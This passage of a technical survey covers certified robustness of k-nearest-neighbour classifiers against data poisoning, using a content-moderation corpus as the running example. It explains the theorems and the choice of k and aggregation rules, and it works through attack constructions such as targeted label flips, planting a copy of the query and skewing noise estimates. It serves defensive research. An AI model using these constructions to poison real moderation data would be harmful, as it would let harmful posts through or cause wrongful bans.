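On CIFAR-10 the new program decided every test case, while the 2022 method decided 36.0% and the vote-gap formula 10.0%. The new program certified exactly as many cases as the 2022 method, so its whole gain came from proving that the other 64.0% were not robust. On every dataset except Iris, the two methods' certified shares differ by less than one percentage point. The 2022 method took about a second per query, while the new program's search took 558 seconds on CIFAR-10. Someone who only wants to know which labels to trust could use the older method and lose little. The search is worth the extra time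 for someone who wants to know whether an undecided label is fragile and which items make it so.

The vote-gap formula in the last column also covers flipped labels and replaced examples, while the other two methods consider only removals. A formula that covers replacements cannot certify anything at a budget of 190 unless k is at least 380, however good the data. Part of the difference between 10.0% and 36.0% therefore arises because the methods assume different attackers.

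### Certificates computed on data that is already poisoned

The definition of robustness used here comes from *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2019). It needs neither a clean corpus nor the query's true label, which suits a moderation team that has neither. If an attacker has added at most n posts, possibly none, and done nothing else, the clean corpus is one of the subsets that the certificate covers, so it would have given the same label.

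This reasoning fails if the attacker has relabelled or deleted posts, because removing posts cannot restore original labels or deleted posts. The clean corpus may therefore not be among the subsets. The vote-gap certificate covers these cases, as long as k is fixed and the number of changes stays within the certified tolerance.

A certificate against removals also gives little assurance about posts that an attacker might add later. In the earlier example, where k = 11 and 400 of the 403 nearest posts are allowed, up to 392 planted posts already in the corpus cannot have decided the verdict. But six new banned posts placed next to the query would reverse it.

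For future additions with a fixed k, the exact tolerance can be computed in one pass through the neighbours. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2022), in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors*, relabel the k neighbours one at a time, from the farthest to the nearest, until the vote changes. The number relabelled is the smallest number of additions that changes the label, and the tolerance is one less. For a vote of 8 to 3, the tolerance is therefore between 2 and 5, as given earlier, depending on where the banned posts lie.

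A falsified label also doesn't show that an attack took place. Li, Wang and Wang planted examples in their training sets, up to the budget, but these were random mutations of existing examples and did not target particular queries. The 94.4% on Letter means that for nearly every test letter, removing some set of 190 or fewer training examples would have changed the label. An attacker who had planted exactly those examples would have determined the label.

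### Many queries against one budget

Certifying each query separately can undercount the predictions that survive when a single poisoned corpus serves all the queries. Suppose rNN breaks ties in favour of "banned" and receives two queries, one with 8 allowed and 3 banned neighbours and the other with 3 allowed and 8 banned. Three replacements are enough to change either label, so neither query can be certified at a budget of three.

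Three replacements cannot change both labels. The three added posts can raise each runner-up from 3 votes to at most 6. The attacker would still have to delete two allowed neighbours of the first query, to reach a tie at 6, and three banned neighbours of the second, to leave banned with 5 votes. No post is both allowed and banned, so these are five separate deletions, and three replacements delete only three posts.

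Jia and colleagues extend this argument to any group of queries whose predicted labels all differ. Let $d_i$ be the number of neighbours with the winning label that the attacker deletes around query $i$. The runner-up can gain at most $e$ votes, so changing the label requires

$$d_i \ge \max\left(s_{a_i} - s_{b_i} - e + t_i,\ 0\right)$$

with the same tie term $t_i$ as in the vote-gap theorem. Because the winning labels differ, the deleted examples are all distinct, and so

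$$\sum_i d_i \le e$$

where the sum runs over the queries whose labels the attacker changes. The worst case is an attacker who starts with the query that needs the fewest deletions, goes on to the next, and stops when the deletions run out. The correctly labelled queries that are left count towards certified accuracy.

With ten queries, a budget of 1,000 and a gap of 1,500 votes at each query, the attacker must delete at least 500 examples to change each label, so at most two of the ten labels can change. Certifying each query separately would guarantee none of the labels, since each would need a gap of about 2,000. Even the joint bound is conservative, because it assumes that every added example votes for the runner-up at every query. In the example with two queries, an added post labelled "banned" narrows the gap at the first query but widens it at the second.

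The argument fails for kNN because an added example takes one of the k places, so the winner can lose a vote without any deletion. A planted post between two queries could push an allowed neighbour out of one retrieved set and a banned neighbour out of the other. The votes lost across the group can then exceed the number of deletions, so the limit on the sum no longer applies.

rNN's gain depends on how the queries are grouped. A group can have at most one query per label, which allows ten on MNIST but only two in a library with the labels "allowed" and "banned". To save places in the groups, Jia and colleagues leave out queries with a gap of roughly $e$ or less, which no grouping can help, and queries with a gap above roughly $2e$, which need no help. They group the rest by repeatedly picking the query with the largest remaining gap for each label. This method produced rNN's 15.1-point gain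 on MNIST with 1,000 poisoned examples and worked better than random grouping.

The joint bound is still a lower bound. Finding the true worst case across many queries is much harder than for one. Vartanian and colleagues prove that finding the best attack by insertion is NP-hard, even with k = 1 and a single planted example. In practice, this means that no known algorithm solves every case without its running time exploding as the problem grows. With k = 1, a planted example changes a query's label if it lies closer to the query than the current nearest neighbour does. This defines a ball around each query, and the best place for the planted example is the point inside the most balls. In two dimensions, one could find that point by drawing the circles, but the proof uses as many dimensions as the underlying puzzle has elements, and text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more.

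This should not reassure a defender much, because an attacker doesn't need the best attack. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023), for example, finds label flips that are provably close to optimal.

### Exact counts when the voters are trained

In plain kNN with a fixed k, flipping a label changes only that example's vote, so counting votes is enough to compute the exact tolerance. In a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, one flipped label can move the boundary and change the predictions for many other points. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies the fewest label changes that let some linear classifier fit the altered training set and give the target point the attacker's label. The paper proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete,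 meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof starts from a network of points joined by links. Each point becomes a training example labelled negative, and each link becomes one labelled positive. To get the target label, the attacker must flip the label of at least one endpoint of every link whose label is left unchanged. Flipping the links' labels never reduces the total number of flips needed. The minimum number of flips is therefore the size of the smallest set of points that touches every link, and finding that set is a classic NP-complete problem.

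Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds instead of the exact tolerance. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. This works because any attack on the whole set must also succeed on every part. They get the upper bound from a modified training procedure. The true number of changes needed can be very small. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels from 0 to 4 was enough to make a linear classifier misclassify a particular 0 as a 4.

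Ensembles trained on separate partitions lie between these cases. A flipped label can change the whole classifier trained on its partition but cannot affect the others. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore first compute how many flips it takes to change each classifier's vote. Suppose three of five classifiers vote "allowed", and changing their votes to "banned" takes 4, 9 and 20 flips. Changing one vote is enough to change the majority, so the attacker needs at least 4 flips and the tolerance is 3. A certificate that assumes a single flip can change any classifier's vote would give a tolerance of 0.

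With more than two labels, the attacker has more ways to close the gap between the winner and a challenger. Moving a vote from the winner to the challenger closes it by two, while moving one from the winner to a third label, or from a third label to the challenger, closes it by one. Trying every combination for ten voters and ten labels could mean up to $2^{100}$ cases. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that it is enough to find the least poisoning each challenger needs to overtake the original winner, even if a third label ends up with the most votes. In that case the third label has also overtaken the winner, so it needs no more poisoning than the challenger did, and the minimum over all challengers includes it. Finding the least poisoning for each challenger is a version of the knapsack problem with one choice per voter, and the time to solve it grows only with the square of the number of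 voters. For kNN, where changing any vote takes one flip, the same calculation reduces to the vote gap.

The method must then find how many flips it takes to change each voter's prediction. For networks with more than two labels, finding the exact number of flips that leads to a particular label is itself NP-hard, so the method uses upper and lower bounds, which nearly coincide in the experiments. For a single network without partitions, the exact tolerance can again be computed, because it depends only on the fewest flips that change the prediction to any other label.

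An earlier exact method for such networks could handle only a few hundred training examples because it had to account for how each flip changes the examples' weights. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this by treating a very wide network as a support vector machine, a classifier whose predictions are weighted sums over the training examples. They cap the weights so tightly that every example's weight equals the cap, whatever its label. A flip can then reverse the sign of an example's vote but cannot change any example's weight. As a result, sorting the votes is enough when there are two labels, and the method can handle all of CIFAR-10.

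## How large should k be, and what limits any choice of it?

A larger k gives an attacker more votes to overturn, but it also brings in posts that are less like the query. Suppose there are two labels, and a share $p$ of the examples near the query carry the majority label. Of the k neighbours, about $pk$ vote for the majority and $(1-p)k$ against it, so the expected gap is

$$pk - (1-p)k = k(2p-1)$$

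With k = 100 and p = 0.8, the expected vote is 80 to 20, a gap of 60. The vote-gap theorem then gives a tolerance of 29 poisoned examples if ties go against the winner. With k = 10 and the same p, the expected vote is 8 to 2 and the tolerance is 2.

### When a wider neighbourhood stops helping

The share p rarely stays the same as k grows. Suppose the 400 posts closest to a query are 80% allowed, and the posts beyond them are 70% banned:

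| k | Expected vote (allowed–banned) | Gap | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80–20 | 60 | 29 |
| 400 | 320–80 | 240 | 119 |
| 700 | 410–290 | 120 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 500–500 | 0 | none |

An extra neighbour widens the vote gap, on average, only if it is more likely than not to have the winning label. For this query the best k is 400, and above 1,000 the predicted label changes.

The best k varies by query, but most systems use one k for all queries, and when it is large, rare kinds of post are the first to be misclassified. If a library holds 30 banned examples of a new scam in an area where everything else is allowed, they are outvoted once k exceeds 60. When k equals the size of the corpus, every query gets the most common label.

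A small k causes errors even without an attacker. If each neighbour independently has the majority label with probability p = 0.8, the minority label wins the vote about 6% of the time with k = 5 and practically never with k = 100.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody measured the trade-off on MNIST, storing all 60,000 training images and classifying 10,000 test images. The average number of replacements or additions needed to cause an error grew almost in proportion to k, while accuracy without an attack fell slightly. With a large k, about 80% of the test images were still classified correctly when the attacker could replace 100 training images for each test image.

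They also attacked other kinds of classifier by planting copies of the test image with a wrong label. The neural networks were more accurate than kNN on clean data but less accurate under this attack than kNN with a large k. Copies of the test image are close to the worst possible additions for kNN, but a stronger attack on the networks may exist, so the comparison probably overstates the networks' robustness relative to kNN.

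An average tolerance can be a poor guide to choosing k. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody prove that the average size of the smallest successful attack, counting queries that are already wrong as zero, equals the accuracy under attack summed over budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on. A k of 5,000 can therefore have a high average because some of its labels survive 2,000 changes, even if no attacker would make that many. An operator who expects at most 20 planted posts would do better to compare values of k by their certified accuracy at a budget of 20, using trusted test examples.

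### Random errors and chosen ones

The vote of 80 to 20 can withstand far more random label flips than targeted ones. Suppose the corpus has 60,000 examples and someone flips 20% of the labels at random, which is 12,000 flips. On average, 16 of the 80 majority votes and 4 of the 20 minority votes change sides, so the vote becomes 68 to 32 and the label is unchanged. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can remove the majority with only about 30 flips, which is 0.05% of the corpus and one four-hundredth of the number flipped at random.

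In general, random flips at rate $\tau$ multiply the expected gap by $1-2\tau$, so with two labels the majority survives on average at any rate below one half. A larger k also protects much better against random flips than against chosen ones:

| Clean vote | Chance that 20% random flips change the label | Chosen flips tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 4–1 (k = 5) | 15% | 1 |
| 80–20 (k = 100) | less than 1 in 10,000 | 29 |

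The chance that random flips change the prediction falls roughly exponentially with k, because most of them would have to favour the same side. The number of chosen flips the classifier can tolerate grows only in proportion to k. Random errors also make an attack easier. After the 12,000 random flips, the gap of 36 leaves a tolerance of 17 instead of 29, a reduction of over a third.

### What random label noise costs in the long run

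Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They assume two labels, and that the probability of each label changes gradually from one point to the next. If each stored label is wrong with probability $\tau$, whatever the true label, the expected error of kNN for k of at least 8 is no more than

$$R^* + \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}\left(R^* + \frac{\tau}{1-2\tau}\right) + C\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/(1+d)}$$

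Here $R^*$ is the lowest error any classifier could achieve, $n$ is the number of stored examples, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $C$ is a factor that grows with $d$ and with how fast the label probabilities can change with distance. Noise affects only the fraction with $\tau$. At 20% noise, that part adds at most 6.7 percentage points at k = 100 and 0.9 at k = 5,000. The last term is the error added by using a wide neighbourhood, and it grows with k. If k grows without limit but more slowly than the corpus, all the terms except $R^*$ vanish, and statisticians call the classifier consistent.

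The result is informative only when $n$ is very large. With 100 dimensions, 60,000 examples and $k = 100$, the power of $k/n$ in the bound is still 0.94, and the factor multiplying it can be far above 1. Text embeddings often have more than 100 dimensions, which brings the power even closer to 1, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a library of this size.

With k = 1, a single mislabelled neighbour is enough to cause an error, and even an unlimited corpus doesn't fix this. If a perfect classifier exists and 20% of the stored labels are wrong, the error of the nearest-neighbour rule approaches 20% as the corpus grows.

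Uneven noise is a different matter. Suppose moderators wrongly mark 40% of bannable posts as allowed, but only 10% of acceptable posts as banned. If a post of a certain kind deserves a ban with probability $\eta$, the share of "banned" labels among its neighbours approaches

$$0.5\,\eta + 0.1$$

This exceeds one half only when $\eta$ is above 0.8. Posts that deserve a ban with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 get through no matter how large k and the corpus become. Gao, Yang and Zhou show that, in the long run, this misled region is the only source of extra error.

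Their remedy is to move the threshold. In the example, a share of 35% "banned" labels corresponds to $\eta = 0.5$, so the system should ban a post at 35% instead of 50%. Their proof assumes that the operator knows the two error rates. Reeve and Kabán (2019), in *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise*, drop this assumption by estimating the rates from the neighbourhoods with the lowest and highest shares of "banned" labels. If some kinds of post certainly deserve a ban and others certainly don't, those shares should be 10% and 60% in the example, and the operator can calculate the error rates from them. Reeve and Kabán prove that the corrected classifier learns as fast as the best possible classifier on clean labels, up to a logarithmic factor.

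This estimate suits honest mistakes better than attacks because it depends on the most extreme neighbourhoods. An attacker could find a neighbourhood where 60 of 100 labels are "banned" and flip the other 40. That would raise the highest share of "banned" labels to 100%, lower the estimated rate of missed bans from 40% to zero, and raise the threshold from 35% to 55% for every query.

Reeve and Kabán's analysis also gives a rate at which k should grow. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the local share of a label differs from its expected value by at most

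$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(3/\delta)}{2k}} + \omega\left(\frac{2k}{n}\right)^{\lambda}$$

where $\omega$ and $\lambda$ describe how smoothly that value varies. More neighbours reduce the chance error in the first term but increase the second. Under standard assumptions $\lambda$ is about $1/d$, and the best k grows like $n^{2/(2+d)}$. In two dimensions, a corpus that grows from 40,000 to 4 million calls for ten times as many neighbours. In 100 dimensions, it calls for about 9% more.

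### Corruption that keeps its distance

Between random noise and a targeted attack lies corruption of any kind that is not crowded together. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, measure crowding by $S$, the smallest distance between any two corrupted points. They add these points to $n$ clean ones and consider every query where the more likely label has a probability of at least $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. With high probability, kNN gives all of these queries that label as long as

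$$\frac{K_1\log n}{\Delta^2} \;\le\; k \;\le\; K_2\, n\,\min\{S^{d},\ \Delta^{d/\alpha}\}$$

where $\alpha$ describes smoothness, $K_2$ is a constant, and $K_1$ depends on how certain the guarantee must be. The lower limit averages out chance errors. The upper limit keeps the neighbourhood small enough to contain only a few corrupted points and stay within one class.

For example, if 40,000 posts are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and the corrupted ones are at least 0.1 apart, a neighbourhood 0.1 wide holds about 400 posts, only a handful of them corrupted. The same spacing limits the whole square to little more than a hundred corrupted posts, so the theorem covers far less corruption than the 20% random noise above. Random noise fails the condition because, among thousands of random errors, some pair will almost certainly be too close together.

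An attacker can break the condition on the smallest distance between posts with two near-identical posts, but these need not do much harm because they still have only two votes. The harm to a query depends on how many corrupted posts fall in its neighbourhood, and the smallest distance is a strict proxy for that number.

Bahri and colleagues illustrate the effect with 100 clean points and 100 mislabelled ones in two dimensions. The mislabelled points form a square grid centred on the boundary between the classes, and k is 10. As the grid shrinks, accuracy falls and the classifier needs more clean points to compensate. Part of this may have another cause, because shrinking the grid also moves many of the mislabelled points closer to the test points.

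The paper mainly uses kNN to remove suspicious examples before training a network. On two image datasets, this worked as well as or better than rival methods when the wrong labels were random. It did worse when mislabeled examples of each class all got the same wrong label, as happens when annotators confuse similar things.

### Budgets that grow more slowly than the corpus

Spacing does not protect against an attacker who can pick the query, because that attacker may corrupt its whole neighbourhood. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody ask what any learning method could guarantee against such an attacker. They consider problems that are learnable in the standard sense, where enough clean examples bring the error below any chosen level, and assume that some classifier of the expected type makes no errors on clean data. They prove that a learner can then reach high accuracy and certify nearly all its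 predictions if the budget $b$ grows more slowly than the number of examples $m$.

The construction resembles Deep Partition Aggregation, with $\sqrt{bm}$ parts in its simplest version. Each part has $\sqrt{m/b}$ examples, and the attacker can corrupt at most a share $\sqrt{b/m}$ of the voters:

| Examples | Budget | Parts | Examples per part | Voters the attacker can corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
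| 1 million | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 316,000 | 316 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 10,000 (1%) | 100,000 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 million (1%) | 10 million | 10 | 10% |

If the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the dataset, each voter gets more examples and the attacker reaches a smaller share of the voters. Neither improves with more data if the budget stays at 1% of the dataset.

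The same balance works for kNN. With k = $\sqrt{bm}$, the attacker controls at most a share $\sqrt{b/m}$ of the votes, and the neighbours make up the same share of the corpus. Both shares shrink as the corpus grows. For a library of 40,000 posts and a budget of 4, this gives k = 400, and the attacker can corrupt at most 1% of the votes. Any k that grows faster than the budget and more slowly than the corpus also works in the long run. The formula is a starting point for tuning, because it doesn't account for how quickly nearby posts change label.

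If the attacker can corrupt a fixed share of the data, however small, there are problems that no learner can solve. The proof uses two parallel circles, one above the other. Points on the upper circle are labelled positive and points on the lower circle negative, so a plane between them separates the classes perfectly. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane now separates the classes perfectly, so the poisoned data looks like clean data from a different problem. A learner that can solve that other problem must give the target the wrong label. The attacker can do this for any target point, so the error under targeted attack approaches 100%.

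This is a worst case over all possible distributions, and some distributions allow kNN to tolerate more poisoning. If a corpus consists of two tight, distant clusters of equal size, each with its own label, kNN with k equal to a cluster's size tolerates flips to about a quarter of the corpus. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody also study points spread evenly over a sphere, with a plane through the centre dividing the labels. In that case the budget can be a fixed share of the data, but the share shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, with enough data, a learner can certify 99% of points when about one example in 50,000 is corrupt, while an attacker who flips 20% of the labels can cause errors on 99% of points. The theorems don't settle what happens at corruption rates between those two figures.

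The damage also depends on whether the attacker knows the query before corrupting the data. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002 that a learner can keep its error roughly proportional to the corrupted share if the attacker must corrupt the data before the query is known. One bad example in a thousand then reduces accuracy by on the order of 0.1%. If the attacker knows each query in advance and can corrupt the original data anew for each one, the same share of bad examples can reduce accuracy to almost zero.

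### How many examples bear on the query

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, by Wang, Levine and Feizi, proposes a limit of about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a corpus of $N$, where $n$ is the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs. The limit applies to each query separately, and the authors expect some queries to be much more vulnerable than others.

A simple case shows where the ratio $N/n$ comes from. There are 1,000 equally common kinds of post, and one kind's label gives no information about another's. A learner needs about 1,000 examples ($n$) to expect one of the right kind. In a corpus of 40,000 ($N$), each kind occurs about 40 times, and flipping half of those labels is enough to defeat any majority. The tolerance is therefore about 20, or half of $N/n$. kNN reaches this limit if k is 40, the number of stored examples relevant to the query, so k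 should double if the corpus doubles.

For a query well inside its class, k can grow in proportion to the corpus without including posts from the wrong class. This is faster than Reeve and Kabán's rate, which has to work for queries close to the boundary between classes. A single k for the whole system has to be a compromise between the two.

The evidence for the conjecture is still limited. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) reports proofs of it for two stylised tasks. In one, the learner must memorise each input's label, much as above, and in the other it must find a one-to-one matching between inputs and labels. The conjecture has also helped researchers improve certified defences based on voting, but this doesn't prove that it holds for images or text.

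According to the same paper, the conjecture can overstate what an attacker can do to many queries at once. In the example, 20 flips can change the label of one kind of post, but changing the labels of all 1,000 kinds takes about 20,000.

### What regression adds

Regression predicts a number instead of a label. The results are still relevant to kNN, because the share of neighbours labelled "banned" estimates the probability that such a post deserves a ban. If this estimate stays within 0.1 of the true probability despite poisoning, kNN gives the more likely label to every query whose true probability is below 0.4 or above 0.6.

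Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, study curves with a single input variable. They use a smoothing spline, which fits the data while penalising sharp bends. Its prediction is a weighted sum of all the observed values, and the attacker must keep corrupted values within a fixed range, so each has limited influence, as a vote does. If the number of corrupted values grows more slowly than the number of examples $n$, the error vanishes as $n$ grows. If the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the values, no method can make the error vanish for every smooth curve.

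With up to about $n^{0.4}$ corrupted values, the spline's average squared error shrinks as fast as it would on clean data. For 60,000 examples, that is about 80 corrupted values, ignoring constants. With more corrupted values, the spline needs more smoothing, which means averaging over a wider stretch of data, much like raising k. The unavoidable error can still be tiny, since with 1% of the values corrupted, the lower bound on the average squared error is about one millionth, up to a constant.

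Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, allow more dimensions and corrupted values of any size. With $q$ of $N$ values corrupted, they prove that the error at the worst point is at least of order

$$\left(\frac{q}{N}\right)^{1/(d+1)} + N^{-1/(d+2)}$$

The second term is present even without an attack. The first comes from an attacker who alters values within a ball of radius $r$, which contains about $Nr^d$ examples. A smooth function can change by about $r$ across the ball. To fake a change of that size, the attacker has to alter about a fraction $r$ of the values in the ball, or about $Nr^{d+1}$ values. Setting this number equal to $q$ and solving for $r$ gives the first term.

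When that term is the larger one, the best neighbourhood has about the same radius. Translated into votes, this gives the following values for a corpus of 40,000 with 400 corrupted labels:

| Dimensions | k | Largest share of votes open to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 10% |
| 3 | about 1,260 | 32% |
| 9 | about 630 | 63% |

Constants could shift these figures considerably, but as the number of dimensions grows, a neighbourhood of the same width clearly holds less of the corpus, so the attacker can fill it more easily.

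Zhao and Wan also compare ways of placing the same number of corrupted values among 10,000 examples. Their first method, which limits the influence of extreme values, works well when the attacker picks examples at random but fails when the corruption is concentrated around two chosen points. In one illustration, it works with 500 corrupted values around two points but fails with 2,000, because more than half the values there are then corrupt. A second method corrects the estimates in such areas using the estimates around them, assuming that the true function has no sudden jumps. It works well under all the attacks they tried, but requires a lot of computation in many dimensions.

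The regression lower bounds don't apply directly to labels. If an attacker raises a post's estimated probability of a ban from 0.1 to 0.3, the regression error is large but the post is still allowed. The bounds also cover every function of a given smoothness, including those that stay near one half over wide areas, where a few votes decide the label. Handwritten digits are rarely that ambiguous. Their images have 784 pixels, but images of the same digit lie close together, which is why kNN could use thousands of neighbours on MNIST and stay accurate.

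## Which aggregation rules resist more corruption?

The system must turn k neighbours into one label. It can take a plain vote, give closer neighbours more weight, or combine numbers such as scores or distances. When it combines numbers, the choice of rule determines whether an attacker needs one corrupted neighbour or about half of them. The choice hardly changes the number needed when there are two labels and all neighbours have equal weight.

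### Five ways to combine numbers

Suppose a system gives each of 11 retrieved posts a harm score and combines the scores into one. The last two columns show how many corrupted scores let an attacker push the result arbitrarily far:

| Rule | How it combines $n$ values | Corrupted values needed | With 11 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | adds them and divides by $n$ | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | drops the $M$ smallest and $M$ largest, then averages the rest | $M+1$ | 3 if $M=2$ |
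| Median of means | splits them into $m$ blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages | $\lfloor (m+1)/2 \rfloor$ | 2 if $m=3$ |
| Median | takes the middle value | $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor$ | 6 |
| Geometric median | takes the point with the smallest total distance to all of them | $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor$ | 6 |

The breakdown point is the number of corrupted values needed to break a rule, divided by the total number of values $n$. Papers use different conventions for it. *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (2023) gives 0 for the mean, which is the limit of $1/n$ as $n$ grows. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives $1/(N+1)$, the fraction of bad values after an attacker adds one to $N$ good ones.

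An attacker can defeat median of means by putting one bad value in each of about half the blocks, since one bad value ruins a block's average. *Robust Score Matching* (2025) gives a breakdown point of about one half for the final step, but this is a share of the blocks. *Robust and Scalable Bayes via a Median of Subset Posterior Measures* (2014) notes that the breakdown point as a share of the data goes to zero if the blocks keep growing, although the number of outliers the method can handle may still rise.

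The trimmed mean has a different weakness, which is that the trimming level $M$ must be chosen in advance, usually as one value for all queries. Zhao and Wan object that corruption is rarely spread evenly. A value that suits most neighbourhoods can fail in the one the attacker targets.

The median avoids both problems, but if clean scores follow a bell curve, it needs about 57% more of them to be as precise as the mean. If their errors are lopsided, the median differs from the mean however many scores there are. Zhao and Wan therefore use a compromise, the Huber loss, which treats small deviations as the mean does and large ones as the median does.

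The geometric median extends the median to vectors:

$$\arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y - v_i \rVert$$

*RoPoLL* (2026) uses it to combine the scores of several language models acting as judges, and some defences for retrieval-augmented generation, discussed later, also combine documents geometrically. Its breakdown point says when the damage becomes unlimited, but not how bad things can get before then. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) proves a bound for that. If $B$ of the $n$ vectors are corrupt, the distance between the geometric median and the mean of the clean vectors is at most

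$$2\left(1 + \frac{B}{n-2B}\right)$$

times the clean vectors' average distance from their own mean. With 11 vectors, the factor is 2.2 for one corrupted vector, 3.2 for three and 12 for five. Clean vectors that agree closely keep the damage small even at the higher factors.

### With two labels, most of these rules are the same

If "allowed" is 0 and "banned" is 1, the median is again the majority label, and the mean is above one half exactly when most posts are banned. The trimmed mean drops the same number of posts from each end, so dropping two from each end turns an 8–3 majority into 6–1, and the attacker still needs three flips. The mean is no longer especially vulnerable, because a corrupted label cannot go below 0 or above 1.

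The geometric median also selects the same label as a plurality vote, even with more than two labels. If each label is a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, the geometric median always lies closest to the most common label. If it lay closer to a rarer label than to a more common one, swapping its coordinates for those two labels would reduce the total distance, which the median already minimises.

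Median of means is the exception. When applied to labels, it takes a majority vote within each block, then a majority vote among the blocks. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) compares it to a majority vote among independent estimates. If nine unanimous posts form three blocks, an attacker who can choose the blocks needs only four flips, two in each of two blocks, while a plain vote would require five.

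### When one post outweighs the rest

Weights change this picture. A weighted vote gives label $y$ the score

$$s_y = \sum_{i:\,y_i = y} w_i$$

Common choices are inverse-distance weights, $w_i = 1/d_i$, and softmax weights, $w_i = e^{-d_i/T}$, where a lower temperature $T$ gives the closest neighbours a larger share of the total weight. Softmax also divides each weight by the sum of the weights, but this doesn't change which class wins.

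In the earlier example of inverse-distance weighting, a single post planted at distance 0.05 weighed 20, enough to outvote 11 allowed posts at distance 1. Raising k to 5,000 only means that the planted post has to come within about 0.0002 of the query. An attacker who knows the query can store a copy of it at distance zero, so the tolerance is 0 for any k.

Softmax weights have a maximum of 1, which sounds safer, but what matters is how much a planted post can weigh compared with a clean one:

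| Weights | Weight of a copy of the query, relative to a post at distance 1 | Replacements that 11 unanimous posts tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 5 |
| Softmax, $T=5$ | 1.22 | 4 |
| Softmax, $T=1$ | 2.72 | 2 |
| Softmax, $T=0.1$ | about 22,000 | 0 |
| Inverse distance | unlimited | 0 |

If a corrupted example can weigh $\rho$ times as much as each clean one, a vote can fail once the corrupted share reaches $1/(1+\rho)$, even if all the clean examples agree. This is why Zhao and Wan require the weights in their regression method to have both an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit caps the influence of each corrupted example, and the lower limit guarantees each clean example some influence.

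### How large a cap is safe?

A cap $c$ on every weight makes it possible to compute a tolerance. Let $W_a$ and $W_b$ be the total weights of the winner and the runner-up, and let $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$ be the weights of the winner's posts. The worst an attacker can do with $e$ replacements is to remove the winner's $e$ heaviest posts and plant $e$ posts of weight $c$ for the runner-up. The label is therefore safe if

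$$\sum_{i=1}^{e} (w_i + c) < W_a - W_b$$

The tolerance to replacements is at least the largest $e$ that satisfies this condition. If all weights and the cap are 1, the left side is $2e$ and the condition becomes the vote-gap theorem with ties going to the runner-up. An attacker who can only flip labels again starts with the heaviest, and each flip closes the gap by $2w_i$.

Suppose eight allowed posts weigh 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and three banned posts weigh 1, 1 and 0.5. The gap is 8.5. With a cap of 2, two replacements close 8 of it and a third closes the rest, so the tolerance is 2, the same as for a plain vote of 8 to 3. With a cap of 4, two replacements close 12, so the tolerance falls to 1. With a cap of 7, one replacement closes 9, so the tolerance is 0.

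Weighted voting with a tight cap can tolerate more poisoned examples than equal weights. If all eight allowed posts weigh 1, the cap is 1, and the three banned posts are distant enough to weigh only 0.2 each, the gap is 7.4 and the tolerance is 3. Weighting helps here because the clean posts that disagree are distant. If the closest posts disagree, weighting makes the label easier to flip.

### Why no rule can beat one half for both labels

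No aggregation rule can always follow the clean posts when they are unanimous but half the retrieved set is corrupt, if the attacker can imitate clean posts. Suppose the retrieved set contains five allowed posts and five banned ones. The attacker could have planted either group, and the ten posts can be identical in both cases. The rule must therefore give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the rule still cannot be right more than half the time in both cases.

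The corresponding result in statistics is that an estimator has a breakdown point of at most about one half if it shifts with the data, so that adding 5 to every value adds 5 to the estimate. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* explains that the result has to be restricted to estimators that shift in this way, because one that always returns the same number ignores the data and so has a breakdown point of 1.

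A rule can tolerate flipped labels on more than half of the neighbours for one label if it tolerates fewer flips for the other. With 11 neighbouring posts, a plain vote tolerates five flips whether the clean posts are all allowed or all banned. If four banned votes are enough for a ban, the rule tolerates only three flips when the clean posts are all allowed, but seven when they are all banned. With k neighbours, the two tolerances can add up to at most k − 1, which is 10 here. If they added up to k, some mixture of allowed and banned posts would have to receive both labels. A platform that worries more about harmful posts getting through than about wrongful bans might accept this trade.

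To tolerate corruption of more than half the posts for both labels, a system needs information that the attacker cannot forge. If three of the 11 posts come from moderators whose accounts are secure, the system can follow those three and ignore the other eight, however many are corrupt. However, three honest votes are wrong by chance more often than 11. Counting one vote per source helps if the attacker controls few sources. Using retrieval rank helps only if the attacker cannot reach the top ranks, which is easy to do by copying the query. The remaining option is to detect corrupted posts by something other than their number.

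### Trimming distances with FCert

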